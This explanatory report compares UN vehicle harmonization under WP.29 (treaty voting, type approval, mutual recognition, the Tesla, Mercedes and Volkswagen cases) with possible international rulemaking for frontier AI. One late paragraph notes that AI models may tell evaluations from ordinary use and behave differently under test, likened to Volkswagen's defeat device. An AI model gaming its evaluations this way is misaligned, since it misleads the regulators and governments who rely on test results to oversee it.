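# WP.29 vehicle harmonization as a precedent for international AI rulemaking

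## What is WP.29, and why compare it with AI rulemaking?

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is the United Nations body in which governments write common technical rules for road vehicles. Regulators and carmakers mostly call it WP.29, short for Working Party 29, a name from its early decades. It meets in Geneva, and its rules cover headlamps, brakes, tyres, seat belts, exhaust gases and noise. In June 2026 it added rules for self-driving cars, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

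The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain all backed those rules. American and Chinese companies also build most of the world's leading AI models, for which no comparable common rules exist. WP.29's long history of work on vehicle parts such as headlamps and brakes therefore has some bearing on the debate about AI.

### The forum and the people in it

WP.29 began in June 1952 as a working party of experts on the technical requirements of vehicles. Its parent is the Inland Transport Committee, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which is one of the UN's five regional commissions. The committee and the commission were both set up in 1947 to help rebuild post-war Europe. According to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), a handbook for countries that may want to join, the commission also gave East and West a place to discuss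 economic matters during the Cold War, and the two sides reached numerous agreements there on common standards.

UNECE has 56 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, but the forum has long included participants from outside that region. Any UN member state may take part, as may a regional body such as the EU. They need only send a letter from an authorised official. The forum took its present name in March 2000, at its 120th session.

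The full forum meets three times a year. Most of the technical work happens in six permanent working parties of specialists, which each meet twice a year. They cover noise and tyres; lighting; pollution and energy; general safety; passive safety (protecting people once a crash happens); and automated, autonomous and connected vehicles. Their abbreviations begin with GR, from the French *groupes des rapporteurs*. GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles, matters most for the comparison with AI. The forum created it in 2018 from an older working party on brakes and running gear. UNECE counts 54.5 meeting days a year in total, including committees.

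Working parties often delegate the drafting of a particular text to an informal working group and then review the draft, according to *UN Vehicle Regulations*, an unofficial guide by GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE wrote in 2019 that the forum had traditionally kept such groups to a minimum, but that complex new technologies were making them more necessary.

Government delegates often come from the agency that regulates vehicles at home. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) heads the American delegation at the State Department's request, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A coordinating committee recommends WP.29's programme of work. Its members are mostly the chairs and vice-chairs of the other bodies, but Japan, the United States and the European Union each have a reserved seat.

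Non-governmental organisations attend as consultants, without a vote. The UN uses the term for trade associations and engineering societies as well as campaigners, and manufacturers mostly take part through such organisations. Between six and fifteen organisations come to a typical session, and fewer go to the working parties and informal groups. UNECE reports that they bring data and advice and, in special cases, pay for tests and share the results. They have sometimes written proposals for regulations at the request of the technical experts. The membership still changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the coordinating committee authorised SAE China, a society of automotive engineers, to take part. Anyone may watch the sessions, but only governments and regional bodies that have joined a treaty may vote on its rules.

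### Two treaties

The forum by itself binds nobody. UNECE calls its rules "optional" until a government adopts them into national law, and the obligations that governments do accept come from treaties that the forum administers. Two of these matter here. (A third, from 1997, covers periodic inspections of vehicles already on the road.)

The 1958 Agreement began as a way to ease trade in vehicle equipment within Europe. Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany, France and Hungary signed it between March and June of that year, so it had members on both sides of the Iron Curtain from the start. Its members, called contracting parties, adopt UN Regulations, most of which cover a single component or technology. Any party that applies a regulation must accept the approvals other parties issue under it, without testing again. This duty, called mutual recognition, covered only systems and parts for sixty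 years, until UN Regulation No. 0 extended it to the approval of whole vehicles in July 2018. The parties had 149 regulations by 2019, and the one on automated driving is No. 185.

A 1995 revision opened the treaty to countries outside UNECE. Japan joined in 1998, Australia in 2000, South Africa in 2001 and South Korea in 2004. The United Nations, which keeps the official list, counted 60 parties after Uzbekistan joined in October 2025. Cambodia joined in February 2026 and Mongolia in April, according to two United Nations (2026) notices, bringing the total to 62. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, AFP's report on the June vote in The Korea Herald, gives the same figure.

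A country that joins, however, chooses which regulations to apply, and it may choose none. Japan started with five, covering reflectors, position and stop lamps, front fog lamps, horns and passenger car brakes. Andorra accepted eight in 2023. Cambodia joined on the condition that no regulation would bind it until it gave further notice, and Thailand, South Korea and Viet Nam joined with similar declarations. A party can also drop a regulation on a year's notice. The figure of 62 therefore overstates how many countries accept one another's certificates for any particular part.

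The United States, China, Canada and India are not parties to the 1958 Agreement but belong to the 1998 Agreement. Japan, the United States and the European Community led the negotiations for the 1998 treaty, and the United States was the first to sign, in June 1998. The treaty entered into force thirty days after Russia became the required eighth member in July 2000. The United Nations' record of the *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* now lists 40 parties. The EU, Japan, Britain and Russia belong to both treaties.

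Parties to the 1998 Agreement write global technical regulations, or GTRs, and have no duty to recognise one another's approvals. A government that votes for a GTR must put the text into its domestic rulemaking procedure, but it may decide against adopting it, and it may keep stricter rules. UNECE says the agreement omits mutual recognition so that countries can help with the drafting even if they are unready or unable to accept foreign approvals. As a result, the forum has to adopt the same text under both treaties to reach all the large car markets, as it did for automated driving in June 2026.

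### One headlamp, two markets

The two treaties rely on different ways of checking that a product meets the rules. Headlamps show the difference well. The first two regulations under the 1958 Agreement covered headlights and their bulbs and took effect in August 1960, according to UK Parliament's *Agreement concerning the adoption of uniform technical prescriptions for Wheeled Vehicles*.

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new headlamp in Germany first submits the design to an approval authority, which in Germany is the Federal Motor Transport Authority. A technical service, a testing body appointed by the authority, measures the beam and the lamp's other properties against the limits in the UN Regulation. If the lamp passes, the authority issues a type approval, a certificate that covers every lamp of that design. The authority must also check that the factory can keep producing lamps that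 match the approved sample. The manufacturer then marks each lamp with an E in a circle and the number of the approving country, such as 1 for Germany or 4 for the Netherlands. Every other party that applies the regulation must accept the certificate, so a Dutch approval is legally as valid in Germany as a German one.

In the United States, the same manufacturer needs no prior approval. Under a system called self-certification, it runs the tests it thinks will establish compliance with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, the American lighting rule, certifies the lamp itself, marks the lens "DOT" for Department of Transportation, and starts selling. NHTSA later buys lamps on the open market, has a laboratory test them, and can order a recall if they fail. The German certificate doesn't count in this process. The American and UN rules also prescribe somewhat different beams, so manufacturers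 often make two versions of one lamp. Canada mostly follows American practice but makes an exception for lighting and accepts lamps with UN approval.

Countries that use self-certification can join the 1958 Agreement, which allows it as an alternative to type approval. South Korea, one such country, has been a party since 2004, though it joined without accepting any regulations. The United States has never taken on the duty to accept another government's finding that a lamp complies. This matters for AI because a government could agree with others on how to test a model and still refuse to rely on anyone else's results.

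### Frontier AI and the rule it lacks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) uses the term for high-performance general-purpose models, which national AI safety institutes evaluate for safety, and traces the idea of frontier AI safety to a statement Anthropic published in March 2023. By July of that year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and in November the British government put the subject on the agenda of its AI Safety Summit.

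A headlamp from 1960 is still a headlamp, but a model at the frontier this year will probably have fallen behind by next year. A rule for "frontier AI" would therefore need a way to decide repeatedly which models it covered.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, as the first binding regulation on AI to affect several countries. The Act applies in every member state without further national legislation, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and reaches companies outside the EU if the results of their systems affect people inside it. But the EU wrote it alone, and the United States and China had no vote. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no test methods. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the headlamp regulation. An equivalent would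 be a single text, adopted by the United States, China and the EU with the force of law in each, that set out what a developer has to demonstrate about a model, by which tests and under whose inspection. If it followed the 1958 model, governments would also have to accept one another's certificates, whereas under the 1998 model they would share the text but each judge compliance for itself.

### What the comparison has to settle

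Proposals for international AI institutions have often started from nuclear, aviation or shipping bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes four institutions, two of them named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also cites a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article whose title includes the words "That Model Has Already Failed".

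WP.29 is a less familiar candidate for comparison with AI rulemaking, but in some respects it is a closer match. In both fields, private companies make the product, sell it across borders and know more about it than the officials who regulate it. Since June 2026, WP.29's rules have also covered software that makes decisions with no human at the wheel.

How useful the comparison is depends partly on speed. According to UN News, the driverless rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving. The technology was also late, which may explain the delay as much as WP.29's pace does. Still, WP.29 meets three times a year and developed around a product that carmakers redesign every few years, while AI developers release new models within months of each other.

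The manufacturers' role is harder to judge. Officials in Geneva rely on industry for data, test results and sometimes draft text, and the firms that provide them have a financial stake in the outcome. Officials regulating AI also depend on developers for much of what they know about the models, so WP.29 is an encouraging precedent if governments there have taken this help and still imposed rules the firms dislike, and a warning if they have not.

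Rival powers can agree on a safety rule and still disagree about which systems meet it. The 2026 rules require a manufacturer to set up audited safety procedures and provide evidence that its system "poses no unreasonable risk". Richard Damm, the chair of GRVA, told AFP that the text was "not a compromise on safety", but deciding whether a risk is unreasonable takes more judgement than checking the brightness of a headlamp. A Chinese and an American regulator could read the same evidence under the same rule and reach opposite conclusions, and under the 1998 Agreement neither would have to accept the other's.

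## How is a vehicle rule drafted and adopted, and who can block it?

At WP.29, governments reach nearly all of their agreement on a rule's wording before the vote. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2025) for the November 2025 session contains 54 proposed changes to existing UN Regulations, and the committee that votes under the 1958 Agreement had a single agenda item for all of them.

### From mandate to final draft

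A new text starts with a mandate. Under the 1998 Agreement, published as UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), a government submits a proposal that explains the purpose of the rule and includes a description or a draft. The treaty's Executive Committee, in which every party has a seat, decides whether to refer the proposal to a working party. The working party must consider whether the rule is technically and economically feasible, how its cost-effectiveness compares with that of the alternatives, and whether the same rule could be adopted under the 1958 Agreement. It must also explain in a written report why it rejected other approaches. The committee can send the work back if it finds the report inadequate.

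For driverless vehicles, an informal working group did most of the drafting. Its six co-chairs came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group built on the work of two earlier groups, one on what an automated vehicle should be able to do and one on how to validate it. It held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings in two years, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Separate GRVA workshops wrote the administrative provisions, and two delegates called "ambassadors" kept the workshops and the drafting group in touch.

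Informal groups usually decide by consensus rather than by vote. When members can't agree on a phrase or a figure, they put it in square brackets and carry on with the rest. They remove the brackets once they agree to keep, change or drop the text. In March 2026, three months before the vote, the Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that the draft texts on driverless vehicles still contained bracketed provisions.

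Some brackets in a draft mark a missing number rather than a dispute. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the last round of changes, several of which replaced a bracketed placeholder with the number 185. The same round also changed the requirements for data recording and for fallback, meaning what the system does when it can't continue driving normally.

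The working party reviews the group's draft and decides whether to send it up. GRVA did so in January 2026 with some of the brackets still in place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that at that meeting the Swiss delegate asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that merely receive another country's approval. The British delegate answered that it applied only to those that grant one. In May, GRVA's experts noticed that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of one of its own working papers. They revised the texts themselves, and GRVA sent the corrected versions to the June session in Geneva.

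WP.29 discusses the text in full session, and the votes take place the same week. Only parties to the 1958 Agreement vote in its Administrative Committee, and only parties to the 1998 Agreement vote in its Executive Committee. Japan belongs to both treaties, so it votes twice on a text meant for both, while the United States votes once.

### The 1958 Agreement: four-fifths, then six months

Under the current revision of the 1958 Agreement, which the United Nations published in 2016, each country has one vote. The committee needs a quorum of at least half the parties, and a new regulation passes the committee with a four-fifths majority of those present and voting. The committee then sends it to the UN Secretary-General, who notifies every party. The regulation is adopted unless more than one-fifth of all the parties object within six months.

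The treaty has 62 parties, so the quorum is 31. Attendance tends to be only a little higher. In March 2026, 35 of the 62 parties that apply UN Regulation No. 177 were present for a vote to amend it, as GlobalAutoRegs records. Suppose that the same 35 were voting on a new regulation and that nobody abstained:

- To pass, the text would need 0.8 × 35 = 28 votes, which is 45% of all the parties.
- To defeat it in the room, opponents would need 8 votes.
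- To block it afterwards, opponents would need more than 62 ÷ 5 = 12.4 objections, so 13.

Parties that missed the meeting can still object in the six months that follow. Seven delegations opposed to a regulation would lose the vote at the meeting, but they could still stop it if they persuaded six absent governments to join them in sending objections to the UN in New York.

Changes to an existing regulation follow the same pattern, except that only the parties applying that regulation vote and object. The treaty's schedules, which govern matters common to all regulations, such as how authorities assess testing bodies and number certificates, are much harder to change. The committee can amend a schedule only by unanimous vote, and a single objection within the following six months blocks the amendment. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a proposal to change the numbering schedule stayed on the agenda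 after November 2018 because some parties weren't in a position to vote on it.

### The EU's 27 votes

Most of the votes are not independent, though the arithmetic above treats them as if they were. The EU is a party in its own right, and its representative may cast the votes of its 27 member states, while no other party has more than one vote.

| Votes cast | Needed to pass | Enough to defeat | Could the EU's 27 pass it alone? |
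|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (bare quorum) | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| 35 | 28 | 8 | No, one vote short |
| 62 (full attendance) | 50 | 13 | No |

With 35 votes cast, the EU needs one other party's vote to pass a text, and the other eight parties can block it only if they all vote against it. With 33 or fewer votes cast, the EU can pass a text alone, but at least four other parties must be present for a quorum.

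The EU had more power before the current revision, when a two-thirds majority was enough (24 votes out of 35). GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* describes a 2014 proposal by Australia, Malaysia, Russia and Japan to raise the threshold to four-fifths, arguing that the EU could reach two-thirds by itself. The EU accepted the change, and a European Parliament summary describes it as consistent with the EU's negotiating objectives.

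The EU has kept its full power to block regulations. Its 27 votes are more than a fifth of any possible turnout, enough to defeat a proposal, and 27 objections are more than twice the 13 needed to stop a regulation after the vote. The EU can also prevent a vote by taking no part, as apparently happened in 2026 with amendments to Regulations 35 (foot controls) and 68 (measurement of maximum speed). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the committee postponed both because it lacked a quorum. Neither regulation applies in EU type approval, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which left them out of the list of texts that the EU should support in June. The lack of EU votes probably explains why there was no quorum.

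The EU also settles its position before its delegates vote. The Commission proposes how to vote, and the Council, which represents the member governments, decides. For the June 2026 session, the Commission sent its proposal on 1 June, ten days after GRVA finished work on the driverless texts. Under that proposal, EU representatives could agree to "minor technical changes" in Geneva without going back to the Council. A government that wants a substantial change therefore has to persuade the Europeans weeks or months earlier, in the working party or the drafting group.

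This may be why the formal majority seldom seems to matter. All 35 parties present voted for the change to Regulation No. 177. In 2025, 37 of 61 parties voted on a change to Regulation No. 172 and 37 of 59 on a change to Regulation No. 134, all in favor. Three votes are a small sample, but they suggest that texts likely to fail don't usually reach the committee.

The allocation of votes would be a serious obstacle for AI rulemaking. Copying the 1958 rules unchanged would give the EU 27 votes and the United States and China one each.

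### The 1998 Agreement: one objection is enough

The 1998 Agreement requires a consensus vote to establish a global technical regulation, which it defines as a vote in which no party present and voting objects. A party that abstains counts as not voting, so it can let a text through without endorsing it. At least half the parties must be present, and the EU and its member states count as one party for this purpose.

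An objector has sixty days to explain its objection in writing to the Secretary-General. If it misses the deadline, its vote counts as a vote in favour. The other parties need not find the explanation convincing, so a government can block a rule with just a letter, if it is willing to accept any embarrassment that follows. The EU may still cast one vote for each member state that has joined the treaty, but those votes cannot override a single objection.

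A working party that can't resolve a point in a draft GTR can ask the parties to the 1998 Agreement for guidance, which they give by consensus under a standing item on WP.29's agenda. The committee can therefore consider a deadlock over a single provision before anybody has to vote on the whole text.

### The two votes of 24 June 2026

Both committees voted on the driverless rules on the same day. Under the 1958 Agreement, more than half of the 62 parties (at least 32) voted, all in favour, according to AFP's report in The Korea Herald. The committee also approved 92 amendments that adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

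According to the session report, twelve parties to the 1998 Agreement voted in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. AFP counted thirteen countries in favour, but the session report is safer to rely on because it lists them by name. India, also a party, appears in neither group. These fifteen delegations are well under half of the treaty's 40 parties, but they presumably made a quorum because the EU and its members count as one.

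The American, Chinese, Russian and European delegations each had a veto that day, and none used it. "Consensus" in this treaty means that no party present and voting votes against, and most of the 40 parties cast no vote of their own.

The vote under the 1998 Agreement established the GTR immediately, but the vote under the 1958 Agreement only opened a period for objections. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft regulation on 30 July, so they have until the end of January 2027 to object. Objections from thirteen parties would block it. The notice still gives the regulation's number provisionally, as [185].

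### Declining a rule

A government that dislikes a new UN Regulation can opt out more easily than it can defeat it. During the six-month notification period, it can tell the Secretary-General that it disagrees, or that it agrees but doesn't intend to begin applying the regulation. In either case, the regulation doesn't enter into force for that country. If the government changes its mind, it can notify the UN and start applying the regulation sixty days later. The regulation takes effect for every existing party that hasn't opted out, except those, like Cambodia, with a standing declaration to the contrary.

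Once adopted, an amendment binds every party that applies the regulation, including those that voted against it. A party that can't accept the amendment must stop applying the whole regulation, and it must still supervise the production of anything it has already approved.

Under the 1998 Agreement, a government that votes for a GTR must put it through domestic rulemaking and seek a final decision "expeditiously", though the text sets no deadline. If it decides against adoption, it must notify the Secretary-General within sixty days and give its reasons. If it hasn't decided after a year, it must report on its progress then and every year after that. Governments that abstained or stayed away have none of these duties, so abstention suits a country that doesn't want the rule but doesn't want to block it for others.

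### Does consensus produce the weakest text?

A common complaint about consensus is that when every government has a veto, the text can demand no more than the most reluctant one will accept. On paper, this should be a problem only for the 1998 Agreement, since under the 1958 Agreement a four-fifths majority can outvote a reluctant minority. But the drafters wanted the same technical requirements under both treaties. A European-led majority could have passed a tougher UN Regulation without American or Chinese consent, and the two texts would then have diverged. The wish for identical texts in effect extended the 1998 veto to the 1958 rule.

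Richard Damm, GRVA's chair, rejected this complaint, telling AFP that the text was no compromise on safety, but he led the work and has an obvious interest in saying so. His denial is also hard to check, because the rules contain few thresholds to compare with an earlier or stricter draft. In March the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This could be because governments couldn't agree on numbers, but it could equally be because nobody has a settled pass/fail test for driving in general.

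China provides better evidence. Its delegate told GRVA in January that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with "additional and more detailed provisions". More detail doesn't always mean more safety, but at least one of the six co-chairing governments evidently wanted to specify more than the common text does.

Some questions were left until after the vote. In May an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts called the definition critical and asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. GRVA deferred the matter to the drafting group's July meeting. The deferral mattered less because an annex already described animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

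Questions of interpretation could matter more. France told WP.29 that work on a separate guidance document had to continue so that countries would apply the rules consistently. The forum extended the drafting group's mandate by three years, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes workshops on implementing the new rules, which are expected to produce proposed amendments. Delegates voted for the duties in June but left some of their meaning to be settled later. That kept the text from failing over details, but the governments had agreed on less than the vote suggests.

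A reluctant government usually doesn't have to apply a WP.29 text it fails to block, which the complaint about consensus also overlooks. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia could abstain and take on no obligations, and the United States could vote yes and still decide against adoption at home. These options reduce the incentive to weaken a text, though a demanding text has limited effect if few countries apply it.

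A weak text would constrain some countries more than others. Under the 1998 Agreement, an American regulator could add its own requirements to the GTR. A party that applies the UN Regulation may also keep stricter national rules, but it has to accept a vehicle approved under the common text even if the vehicle doesn't meet those rules. The standard that the drafters in Geneva treat as a minimum therefore becomes the most that the country may demand of an approved import.

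## What does mutual recognition do, and what could states recognise for an AI model?

Mutual recognition makes sense only if the first authority examined the product well. The 1958 Agreement therefore regulates each stage of an approval, from the application to the withdrawal of a certificate.

### The life of an approval

A manufacturer may apply to the authority of any country that applies the regulation, but the treaty text that the United Nations published in 2016 allows only one application for each type of product. Authorities must also give other parties, on request, a list of the approvals they have refused or withdrawn, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to quietly try a second authority after a refusal.

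A technical service then tests the product in its own laboratory or supervises tests at the manufacturer's. Some regulations let an accredited manufacturer act as its own technical service. Since one type can include many variants, the authority must pick the variant likely to perform worst, a practice called "worst-casing", and record its reasons. If the regulation's wording leaves a significant question open, the authority has to tell its counterparts abroad how it proposes to answer it and give them fourteen days to comment. Questions the authorities can't settle this way go to WP.29's working parties.

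Once the authority has issued the certificate, foreign officials can't demand more tests, but they can ask for the information behind the decision. The authorities also share an online database, which held about 132,000 approvals from 22 authorities in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That is probably only a fraction of the certificates in force, since the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says it alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and parts, though some of those presumably fall under EU law only.

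The authority must check production. It can inspect the factory, accept an ISO 9001 quality-management certificate, or ask another country's authority to inspect on its behalf. Afterwards it reviews the manufacturer's controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors may take random samples.

The manufacturer must report any change in the approved design to the authority that issued the certificate, and only that authority may amend the certificate. If the change is unlikely to have an appreciable effect on safety or the environment, the authority revises the file. If the change requires more tests, the authority grants an extension, and a large enough change may require a new approval.

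A party that finds approved products in breach of the regulation must inform the authority that approved them, which then has three months to get the fault corrected. It can take up to three more months if no other party applying the regulation objects. If the fault remains after that, the authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. In the meantime, other governments may ban the sale and use of the product on their own territory. This safeguard covers only products that fail to match the approved type or the regulation. A government that considers a conforming product dangerous must either seek an amendment to the regulation or stop applying it after giving a year's notice.

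### Mercedes in Germany, Tesla in the Netherlands

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. On 20 November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced that the German Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved such a system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, under the regulation. CNA (2026) reports that it was Germany's first approval of point-to-point assisted driving, which covers a whole planned route, including city streets.

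Mercedes is starting with selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich and plans to cover the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027. Owners of suitable cars will be able to add the functions by an over-the-air update, according to *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026). The company hopes to enter other countries that apply the regulation once a harmonised framework takes effect in January 2027. If the ordinary treaty procedure then applies, those countries will have to accept the German certificate without voting or running their own tests.

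Tesla's system does a similar job. Tesla sold it in Europe as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until October 2026, when it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW approved it on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of track and public-road tests. Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz získal v Německu povolení pro asistenta, který zvládá celou trasu*, which compares the two cases, points out that this approval rests on an exemption. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), EU law lets an authority approve technology that doesn't fit the existing rules if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe.

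Such an exemption is valid at first only in the country that grants it. Other member states may recognise it, but they have no duty to do so until the European Commission authorises it for the whole EU, which requires the backing of a committee of national experts. The 1958 Agreement has a similar procedure for new technologies, in which the provisional approval is also limited to one country. Tesla's case is therefore some evidence of what governments do when recognition is voluntary.

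Eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD by 19 November, when Italy joined them, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Slovenia did so without doing its own tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Denmark recognised it on 10 June, although the Danish motoring association said it had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to the European Transport Safety Council (2026), a road-safety group. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* quotes a May email in which a Finnish official asked colleagues whether Tesla was really offering hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads. Finland recognised the approval later in the year.

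Sweden, Germany and France objected to Tesla's driver-assistance system. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Sweden's Transport Administration wrote a letter opposing EU approval unless Tesla removed a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by as much as 50%. Germany did not recognise the Dutch approval but promised to support one for the whole EU, and Tesla changed the system's name and speed setting after objections from Berlin. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the new 10% cap in early November. France had refused to authorise the system as it stood but now intends to vote for it, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026).

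The committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By Tesla Mag's count, the twelve countries that already allow the system, plus Germany and France, make 14 states with 62.4% of the population, so approval would need at least one more country even if all fourteen voted yes. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission also wants further safety changes first. If the EU refuses, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and the other countries will have to withdraw the approvals they based on it.

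Germany could bargain over the speed setting because it was free to refuse the system. If RDW had granted a routine approval under Regulation No. 171, Germany would have had to admit the system from the start.

### Relying on one authority

The main weakness of mutual recognition is that every party depends on the competence and independence of whichever authority the manufacturer chose. The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles keep this arrangement, as the British delegate confirmed in January in reply to Switzerland.

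The Dutch review shows why other countries might worry. Tesla gave the Dutch authority, RDW, its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers consider misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Internal emails also show Tesla pressuring RDW during the review, according to Schröder's *Tesla FSD in Europa* (2026). This doesn't show that RDW did its work badly, because it also had its own tests and it is unclear how much weight it gave Tesla's figures.

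In June the Dutch reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so about 0.12 deaths would be expected over that distance with ordinary drivers (24 million × 5 ÷ 1 billion). That is far too little driving to tell whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less likely.

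In June, ETSC urged transport ministers not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered its safety questions. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC also objects that the committee decides on exemptions in private, even though its vote on Tesla will in effect set policy for assisted driving in general. Under the 1958 procedure, too, a country that obtains an exemption must propose a matching change to the regulation.

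### Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software ran the exhaust controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe.

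The Volkswagen case does not support American self-certification, because emissions are an exception to that system. The Environmental Protection Agency had certified the cars before they went on sale, just as European authorities had. The difference was in the follow-up. West Virginia University researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road, and federal and Californian regulators pressed Volkswagen to explain the discrepancy. They withheld certification of its 2016 diesel models until the company confessed.

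In Europe, the Commission's research centre had found years earlier that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, yet no approval authority uncovered the software. The laboratory test was so easy to recognise partly because of how governments and carmakers had designed it. The Volkswagen group held approvals from Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Britain, and only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw its approval. In December 2016 the Commission opened legal proceedings against all four countries for failing to penalise the company.

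A dispute over Fiat showed the same dependence. In 2016 German officials reported that some Fiat models reduced their exhaust treatment after about 22 minutes. The official test lasted about 20 minutes. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the finding. Germany couldn't cancel an Italian approval, so it had to take the matter to the European Commission.

The EU then rewrote its approval law. Since September 2020, member states have had to test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also assesses the national authorities. A separate reform added emissions tests on public roads.

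WP.29 has no inspector with comparable powers. GlobalAutoRegs records that in the first half of 2016, while governments were settling the current revision of the 1958 Agreement, Germany asked for a stricter approval procedure, citing "recent incidents of non-compliant vehicles and approvals", but its delegate said it had to follow the EU's majority decision in favour of the draft. The treaty still leaves enforcement to the authority that granted the approval, though the other parties can ban a non-conforming product at home.

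### What could a government recognise in AI?

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of interoperability as deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. One benefit it lists is that companies operating across borders would find it harder to choose a convenient regulator. Mutual recognition could serve that aim or defeat it, depending on what governments agree to recognise.

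The closest equivalent of type approval would be a certificate for one version of a model. A version is easier to identify than a headlamp in one respect, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that can be copied exactly. An authority could record a digital fingerprint of the file, and anyone with a copy could check that it was the approved one.

But developers update their models often, and a model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, filters and tools around the weights. For each change, the authority would have to choose between revising the file, extending the approval and requiring a new one. The vehicle criterion, whether a change is likely to have an appreciable adverse effect, would be hard to apply, since a little extra training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to change. Authorities can approve software updates,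 but the process can delay them. TechCentral.ie reports that European authorities test each update to Tesla's system before release and that new features reach American drivers first.

Most people use the leading models over the internet, so they can't check a fingerprint for weights that stay on the developer's servers. A foreign authority would have to inspect those servers or trust the home authority to do so. It could still order the service blocked on its own territory if the model didn't match its certificate. Blocking is a weak remedy once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards without telling an authority, and withdrawing the certificate doesn't delete the copies.

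Recognising a test result would bind the receiving government to much less than recognising an approval. The government would accept that a particular version of the model could or could not do something when tested by a particular method, then decide for itself whether to allow the model. An update makes the result out of date, but a laboratory can rerun an automated test quickly. Remote access is enough for some tests, provided the developer confirms which version is being tested and switches off its filters where the test requires it.

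Published weights make test results easier to trust, because any government with enough computing power can repeat the test. But the tester would need to examine the model after someone had tried to remove its safeguards, since users will be able to do the same.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. Researchers have found that advanced AI models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Its test results would then be misleading, and if many governments relied on one familiar test, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion.

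Governments could also recognise an audit of the developer, covering how it tests its models and controls their risks. The 1958 Agreement provides a precedent, since one authority can inspect a factory for another and send it a statement listing the sites, the activities assessed, the documents examined and the date. An audit stays useful when a model changes because it concerns the organisation, but the three-year interval allowed for vehicle factories would be too long for a company that releases new models every few months. Remote access causes little difficulty, since auditors can visit the developer wherever its users live. An audit can cover how carefully a developer decided to publish its weights, but not what other people do with them afterwards.

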